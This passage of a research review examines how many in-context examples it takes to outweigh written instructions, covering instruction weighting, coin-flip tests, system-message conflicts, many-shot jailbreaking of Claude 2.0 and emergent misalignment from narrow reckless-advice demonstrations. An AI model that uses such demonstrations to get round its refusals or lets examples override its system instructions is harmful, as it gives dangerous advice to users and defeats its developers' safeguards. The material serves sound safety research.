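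Training can determine how much weight a model gives to a written description. Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on prompts whose descriptions were right 90% of the time. The networks gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88, even in a test where every description was right. Without examples, they had no evidence that this test was different.

### The effect of reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues gave six language models the number-guessing task, with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering). They could not turn reasoning off in Claude Haiku 5.5. Each ESS below is for correct descriptions and is the median of the values at 1, 2 and 4 listed numbers.

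| Model | c = 4, no reasoning | c = 4, reasoning | c = 36, no reasoning | c = 36, reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ideal predictor | 3.5 | 3.5 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.9 | 3.3 | 10 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.7 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 3.3 | – | 28 |

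Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of the value of the precise description. With reasoning, four of the six came within 0.3 of the ideal predictor's typical error of about 9.4. Of the other two, gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes, and Haiku 5.5 did badly when it had only one number to work from.

The values of 34 for Qwen and 24 for gpt-oss come from comparing the models' errors with the ideal predictor's learning curve. Without a description, the models' errors stopped falling at around 32 numbers and never got as low as they were with a description.

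The comparison is cleanest for Opus 4.6, because its two runs differed only in the reasoning setting, while the open models' runs also used different software. To check that the models used the stated precision and weren't just benefiting from a more accurate mean, Nguyen and colleagues labelled the precise descriptions as c = 4. The ideal ESS fell to 13.7. With reasoning, the ESS of Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma 4 fell to between 11 and 14, so these models took the stated precision into account.

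The version with a 10% chance of error gave a similar result. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 reached the ideal ESS of 5.0, GPT-6 Sol reached 4.8 and Haiku 5.5 reached 3.2. Without reasoning, Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol each reached only about 1.

They could do this only because the prompt specified where the mean would come from if the description was wrong. When the prompt gave a 50% chance of error but listed the mean in that case only as "unknown", GPT-6 Sol's reliance on the description hardly changed with the numbers it was given. Opus 4.6 and Haiku 5.5 adjusted their reliance by less than a third of the ideal amount. Real instructions rarely include a probability of error, let alone an account of what holds if they are wrong.

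Giving a description too little weight reduces error when the description is irrelevant. When Nguyen and colleagues used precise but irrelevant descriptions, open models without reasoning had typical errors of 35 to 64 after four numbers. A predictor that trusted the description completely had an error of 124.

### Everyday wording

Rewording a description without changing its information can change whether it outweighs the same examples. Nguyen and colleagues tried four wordings of the description on open models without reasoning. The table shows the weight the models gave to the description after seeing four numbers, with a stated spread of 10. A weight of 0.5 means the description and the examples count equally. The ideal weight for the formal wording is 0.90.

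| Wording | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Formal, with a normal distribution | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| "About" the mean, "give or take" the spread | 0.82 | 1.45 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Mean ± spread | 0.74 | 1.15 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| An earlier estimate with a standard error | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

With the formal wording, four examples already outweighed the written description, though it should have taken 36. With "give or take", Gemma 4 31B instead gave the description too much weight, and its predictions overshot. An informal phrase doesn't define an exact distribution, so it has no single correct weight, but that hardly justifies a change from 0.18 to 1.45.

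Reasoning doesn't solve this problem. For the vaguest description, with a spread of 60, the description's ideal weight after four example numbers is 0.20, so the examples should easily outweigh it. Haiku 5.5 with reasoning gave the description a weight of 0.72 when the prompt used "give or take" and 0.93 when it used "±", and often repeated the stated mean.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested descriptions without numbers. The model had to sort office messages into two folders by a hidden rule, one of 60 possibilities. A specific note about the company's policy narrowed these to two. After two sorted messages, the note helped an ideal predictor as much as 11.4 further examples would have. The figure was 9.9 for Haiku 5.5 and 9.5 for GPT-6 Sol, both with reasoning. This suggests that at least some models can give a plain instruction roughly the weight it should have, measured in examples, if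 it clearly rules possibilities in or out.

GPT-6 Sol without reasoning had a higher ESS on the same note (13.5), but its error was nearly five times the ideal predictor's. It learned so slowly from sorted messages that it needed many of them to match the note's effect. A high ESS can therefore result from poor use of examples as well as from good use of instructions.

All these tasks are synthetic, and most of the descriptions agreed with the examples. The tasks measure how many examples a sentence can replace. This equals the number needed to outweigh the sentence only when the model averages the sentence and the examples in the ideal way.

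### Stated odds and observed coin flips

Gupta and colleagues tested small open models on coin flips and concluded that examples outweigh an explicit statement of the coin's bias. They first told the models how often the coin landed on heads, without showing any flips. Base models mostly gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%, whatever rate they were told. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated rate was 0% or 100%.

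They then showed the models sequences of flips. Three flips improved Llama 3.1 8B's predictions considerably, but even after 100 the predictions did not fully match the coin's true bias.

However, the experiment does not clearly set the flips against the written statement. The main text describes the flips as replacing the statement, although the caption for a comparison of model sizes also mentions a statement of bias. The flips in that comparison came from a coin with the same 20% bias, so the statement and the flips would have agreed. The results show that small models learn a bias better from flips than from a sentence, but not how many flips it would take to override a sentence the model was following.

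Old flips also lose influence. Gupta and colleagues changed the coin's bias from 75% to 25% heads after 50 flips and fitted a discount factor to each model's predictions. Each new flip multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by this factor. The factor was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version, which limits their effective memory to about 8 and 2 flips respectively. If those values held in general, a thousand flips would provide no more evidence against a written statement than a few dozen. They may not hold for a coin whose bias never changes, because it is reasonable to favour recent flips just after a change. Gupta and colleagues report that instruction tuning generally shortens this memory, though it lengthened Mistral 7B's.

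Newer tests suggest larger models can also give coin flips too much weight. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 flips, one per conversation turn, without stating the coin's bias. The smaller models' predictions stayed too close to 50%, while those of the larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. Smaller models could also give visibly different predictions when the same flips came in a single message, so an example in a past turn may not have the same effect as one in a list.

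### Earlier turns against a system message

A system message contains a developer's standing instructions and normally comes before the conversation. In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow these instructions when later text conflicts with them. They adopted a ranking proposed by OpenAI researchers, which gives system messages the highest priority, followed by the user's current message, the conversation history and the output of tools. A model should therefore follow the system message over contrary examples in earlier turns. The ranking doesn't specify what a model should do when the examples and the instruction are in the same message.

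In one of their tests, the system message set formatting rules, and the conversation included one earlier turn. The table shows, as a percentage, how well models followed the rules in their next response. The average covers six models, most of them from 2024.

| Text that conflicts with the system message | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.8 | 69.5 | 79.6 |
| Earlier response | 78.1 | 57.2 | 68.9 |
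| Earlier response and the user's earlier instruction | 73.2 | 35.9 | 59.5 |
| Both of these and the user's current instruction | 28.6 | 6.3 | 17.7 |

An earlier response that breaks the rules is in effect one demonstration against the system message, and it lowered compliance by 10.7 points on average. That is a large effect for a single example, but models still followed the instruction much more often than the example. Each further example could have a larger or smaller effect, so this result alone can't predict how many it would take to override the instruction.

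A contrary instruction in the current message had a much larger effect, lowering compliance by a further 41.8 points. But when the formatting rules were in the current message, the contrary earlier turn hardly mattered, and the average score was 84.2. Telling three of the models to prioritize the system message made no noticeable difference overall.

Position may explain part of this pattern. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models on conflicting instructions while keeping the wording fixed. When two conflicting lines were in a single message, the models followed the first 72 to 95% of the time. When the lines were in separate messages, the models followed the first 23 to 63% of the time.

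A system message at the start lost most of its conflicts with later lines in every Qwen model, but won most of them in OpenAI's two gpt-oss models whenever it affected the response at all. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, the same text won less often as a real system message than as a labelled user message.

Laddha and colleagues tested instructions against other instructions, not against examples. Still, their results mean that an experiment with an instruction followed by a hundred examples measures the effect of order as well as the effect of the examples. Order may also have affected how well Anil and colleagues' written warning worked, since part of it came after the examples.

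## How variety and contradiction among examples change the number

Two prompts with the same number of examples can have very different effects, depending on whether the examples repeat each other, how many subjects they cover, and whether any of them contradict the rest. The formulas for the crossover point don't account for these differences, so they treat any 50 examples as having the same effect.

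### Repeated examples

Repeating a demonstration lengthens the prompt without adding evidence. In *From Compression to Expression* (2025), adding new examples raised accuracy, while repeating existing ones left it largely unchanged.

*VL-ICL Bench* (2024) found a partial exception in Qwen-VL-Chat, a model that processes images. Duplicating a single example helped it attach an invented name to a kind of object, but the benefit didn't appear consistently on other datasets. Repetition may help a model pick up a pairing it would otherwise miss, rather than provide more evidence for a rule.

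The Bayesian law assumes that each demonstration is new evidence. If only 20 of a prompt's 100 demonstrations are distinct, its effect may therefore be closer to that of a 20-demonstration prompt.

### One category or many

Anil and colleagues tested whether demonstrations from one category of harmful request affect Claude 2.0's response to a request from another. Demonstrations from a single different category did not transfer. Demonstrations from many categories, excluding that of the final request, produced about as many harmful responses as demonstrations from the final request's own category.

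The second result was weaker when the researchers repeated the varied version with each of their four categories as the target. For most targets, varied demonstrations were less effective than matching ones, though the rate still rose steadily with the number of demonstrations. The researchers say the overall pattern held for most categories, but they show the single-category failure for only one pair.

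When all the examples concern one subject, a model can conclude that the assistant in the dialogue ignores its usual limits altogether, or that it ignores them only on that subject. Both conclusions fit the examples equally well, so adding more examples on that subject doesn't help the model decide between them.

Suppose a model initially assigns the narrow exception 19 times the probability of the broad one. Examples from one category can raise the probability that some exception applies, but they leave the ratio at 19 to 1, so the probability of the broad exception can't pass 5%, even with a thousand examples. Examples from several categories are evidence against the narrow exception, so the probability of the broad one can then rise as the crossover formulas describe.

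This would explain why the single-category prompts failed, but it isn't the only explanation. Bertsch and colleagues found that models on classification tasks mainly look up demonstrations that resemble the question. A varied prompt is more likely to contain an example close to the final request, even if no example comes from that request's category. The test therefore doesn't establish whether the model inferred a general character or found a near match.

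### Narrow examples with broad effects

Researchers first noticed emergent misalignment in fine-tuning, where training a model on one kind of bad behaviour also made its answers worse on unrelated subjects. In October 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples in a prompt can have the same effect.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant offering reckless financial advice, then asked it one of 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer was both coherent and misaligned. The researchers repeated this with ten separate sets of eight examples, and did the same with reckless advice about extreme sports.

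Answers were misaligned 30.6% of the time after the financial examples and 32.3% after the sports examples. Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, so the researchers also looked at 35 that involved neither. The rates hardly changed, at 28.6% and 31.4%. People who labelled a sample of the answers without knowing which prompt produced them got similar figures.

The effect depends heavily on the model. The next table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after demonstrations of bad financial advice and after demonstrations that stated false beliefs.

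| Model | Financial advice | False beliefs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.6 | 16.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each zero comes from only 32 answers. A model that gives misaligned answers 5% of the time would produce none in 32 about one time in five, so these models may not be completely immune. Liu and colleagues also tested open Qwen and Mistral models with 8 to 128 demonstrations and found no consistent effect. Most of those models refused or became incoherent.

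More examples did not strengthen the effect in Gemini. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned at each number of examples.

| Demonstrations | Financial advice | False beliefs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 40.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 39.7 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 39.7 | 14.3 |
| 16 | 27.4 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| 48 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| 64 | 7.8 | 12.7 |

The argument about narrow and broad exceptions predicts the flat stretch from two to eight financial examples. Two examples may be enough for the model to infer that it is imitating a reckless adviser, and further examples about money provide no evidence of whether the recklessness extends to other subjects. The later fall needs a different explanation. Liu and colleagues report that refusals became more common in longer prompts, but they used only one set of examples for this test, so they can't separate the effect of the number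 of examples from the effects of their content or the prompt's length.

These results are compatible with the failure that Anil and colleagues observed. Liu and colleagues asked harmless questions, which a model has not been trained to refuse, so the demonstrations had to change only the kind of advice it gave. In Anil and colleagues' test, the demonstrations also had to make the model comply with a request it had been trained to refuse, which generally takes many more of them.

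The subject of the examples also matters. Examples of bad medical advice led Gemini to give misaligned answers 4.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for financial advice in the same test. Since the effect can vary this much by subject within one model, its failure to spread between one pair of categories in Claude 2.0 doesn't rule out spread between others. The choice of model may matter just as much, given the difference between Gemini and Opus 4.8.

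The same eight examples can have different effects depending on how the prompt presents them. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one set of financial examples produced misaligned answers 37.5% of the time when presented as ordinary demonstrations. The rate fell to zero when the prompt labelled the examples as negative, and to 0.8% when it presented them as case reports about other people, although both prompts still contained the bad advice. A count of demonstrations therefore has to exclude examples that the model treats as information about someone else's behaviour.

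### One wrong example among several

One example can also contradict the others. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, changed one example in prompts containing up to eight. The models could solve the tasks only from the examples. One task was to work out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stood for, and the other was to learn the meanings of invented words.

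Across four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, one corrupted example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 points and by as much as 58. The loss persisted when seven correct examples surrounded the corrupted one. The size of the loss varied considerably with the corrupted example's position, although each example was equally informative about the rule.

Among the arithmetic answers that changed from right to wrong, 81% in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama 3.2 3B followed the operation in the corrupted example. This is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian law. A single worked sum nearly rules out most other operations, so seven correct examples should decisively outweigh one corrupted example.

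Jiao and colleagues then looked for where in the model the minority rule gains influence. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each rule in the model's internal state at each layer. With one corrupted example in the prompt, the probes detected both the correct and the corrupted rule in the early and middle layers. The logit lens, which converts internal states into word probabilities, gave almost no probability to either rule until the late layers.

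When all the examples agreed, the correct rule had a probability of 0.532 in the last layer shown, and the corrupted rule had a probability of zero. With one corrupted example, the correct rule's probability fell to 0.393 and the corrupted rule's rose to 0.221, more than a third of their combined probability.

Jiao and colleagues attribute this to two groups of attention heads. In the first stage, which they call conflict creation, heads in the early and middle layers attend too much to certain positions, and their output changes sharply if the example there is wrong. In the second stage, conflict resolution, heads in the late layers reduce their support for the correct rule.

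Switching off a few of these heads, from either group, improved accuracy on corrupted prompts, while switching off random heads lowered it. The largest improvement was 11.1% for the first group, in Llama 3.2 3B, and 10.3% for the second group, in Qwen3-0.6B. These gains are relative, so an accuracy of 50% would rise to about 55%. In Qwen3-4B, switching off heads from either group improved accuracy by no more than 2%. The heads contribute to the errors, but in some models they evidently cause only a small share of them.

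The position of a contradicting example can reverse the outcome. When all eight examples in *In-Context Fixation* had the same label, replacing the last with a correctly labelled example of the other class raised accuracy on that class from zero to 100%. The same replacement at the start of the prompt had no effect. A single refusal added to a many-shot prompt likewise had more effect at the end than at the start.

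Recency alone could produce such a reversal only if older examples lost influence very quickly. Gupta and colleagues fitted rates for this loss to coin flips. At their rate for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the last of eight examples would slightly outweigh the previous seven combined, but in the base version the seven would outweigh the last by more than four to one. The fixation tests used base models, so the final example may have succeeded partly because it agreed with the word's ordinary meaning.

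### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Examples can also interfere with each other even when all of them are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept the number of demonstrations at 32 and altered between a quarter and all of them. In the film-review task, they changed sentences such as "this film is wonderful" to "I can't say this film is wonderful" and changed the label to match. Every example remained correct, and the prompt also stated the task.

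Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell in all the model families tested, and in some cases it was lower than with no examples. It generally fell more in smaller models, on harder tasks and when a larger share of the examples was altered. Adding irrelevant numbers to worked mathematics problems, without changing the answers, also reduced performance.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model uses its examples to infer the task, what kind of text to expect, and which features matter. After many negated sentences, it may expect a reversal of meaning where there is none. Further tests, including some with final questions altered in the same way, led them to reject the explanation that the models couldn't understand the altered sentences.

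Most of the many-shot experiments used examples that closely matched the questions. A crossover point measured this way may be too low for overriding a default on questions that differ from the examples in style or subject.

### Share or absolute number

Suppose that a prompt contains some demonstrations against the default and some that follow it. The Bayesian law from Arora and colleagues gives a simple prediction if the two kinds are equally informative. Each demonstration of the default cancels one against it, so only the difference between their numbers counts. If N is the total and s is the share against the default:

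```
net demonstrations = N·s − N·(1 − s) = N·(2s − 1)
```

The total number of demonstrations a mixed prompt needs to reach even odds is the number an unmixed prompt would need, divided by 2s − 1. The next table applies this formula to the earlier illustration, where 27 unmixed demonstrations overcame prior odds of 10,000 to 1.

| Share against the default | Total needed | Number against the default |
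|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 27 | 27 |
| 90% | 33 | 30 |
| 75% | 53 | 40 |
| 60% | 133 | 80 |
| 50% | No number is enough | – |

Under this law, an override can happen only if the share is high enough, and the absolute number of demonstrations then determines when it happens. With a share of 75%, the probability of the demonstrated behaviour is about 0.003 after 20 demonstrations and above 0.999 after 100.

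If three quarters of the examples show a behaviour, a model might give that behaviour a probability of about 0.75, whether the prompt has 20 examples or 100. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, found something like this in a small model they trained from scratch. The model learned to pick out a character from a string by its position, and each training prompt demonstrated only one position. When the researchers mixed examples for two positions in one prompt, the model's probabilities for the two answers roughly matched the proportions of the examples.

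Large models matched the mixture less closely. Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B prompts with 20 examples of each of three or four tasks, in random order. The models usually gave noticeable probability to at least two tasks, but they had clear preferences. Llama 3 70B favoured writing sums in digits over writing them in words, and GPT-3.5 favoured naming a country's capital over naming its continent. These preferences fit the idea that equal numbers of opposing examples cancel and leave the model's prior preferences in place, but full cancellation would not by itself explain why the models spread probability over several tasks.

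Most experiments on contradictory labels vary the proportion of wrong labels while keeping the number of examples fixed. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 16 film-review examples for each label and mislabelled a growing proportion of them. Accuracy fell sharply as that proportion rose. The model's reasoning was longest when 75% of the labels were wrong and shorter when all of them were. Labels that are all wrong are apparently easier for the model to interpret than labels that are mostly wrong.

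*In-Context Fixation* also kept the total number of examples at eight, in a task with four animal labels. The table shows the average probability of "dog" for descriptions of dogs.

| Examples labelled "dog" | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Equal share with the other labels | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The first few examples of a label make the most difference here, and additional ones add less. In the two-label version, Qwen3 8B answered 42% of items correctly when seven of the eight examples had the opposite label, but none when all eight did. One exception can therefore have far more effect than its share of the prompt would suggest. The 42% may be an average of prompts where the exception came late and changed the answer and prompts where it came early and didn't.

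None of these experiments can separate the effect of share from the effect of number, because raising the share of one kind of example in a prompt of fixed length also raises its number. Jiao and colleagues come closer, since they kept one corrupted example while adding correct ones. Both the Bayesian law and share-matching predict that the corrupted example's influence should shrink. The loss persisted at eight examples, which is evidence against a simple version of either, though longer prompts might still reduce it.

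*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of prompts in which each demonstration includes an instruction and some of the instructions contain errors, such as typos. Whether a longer prompt overcomes the errors depends on whether the evidence for the intended task grows faster than the combined harm from the errors. A few errors eventually stop mattering as the prompt gets longer, but if every demonstration has its own error, the harm grows along with the evidence, and more examples may never remove it.

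A direct test would separately vary the total number of demonstrations and the share that show the target behaviour, for instance with 20, 60 and 180 demonstrations at shares of 60%, 75% and 90%. If the absolute number matters, the probability of that behaviour should rise with the total at each share, rather than stay the same as it would if only the share mattered. Randomizing the order would keep the last few examples from deciding the result.
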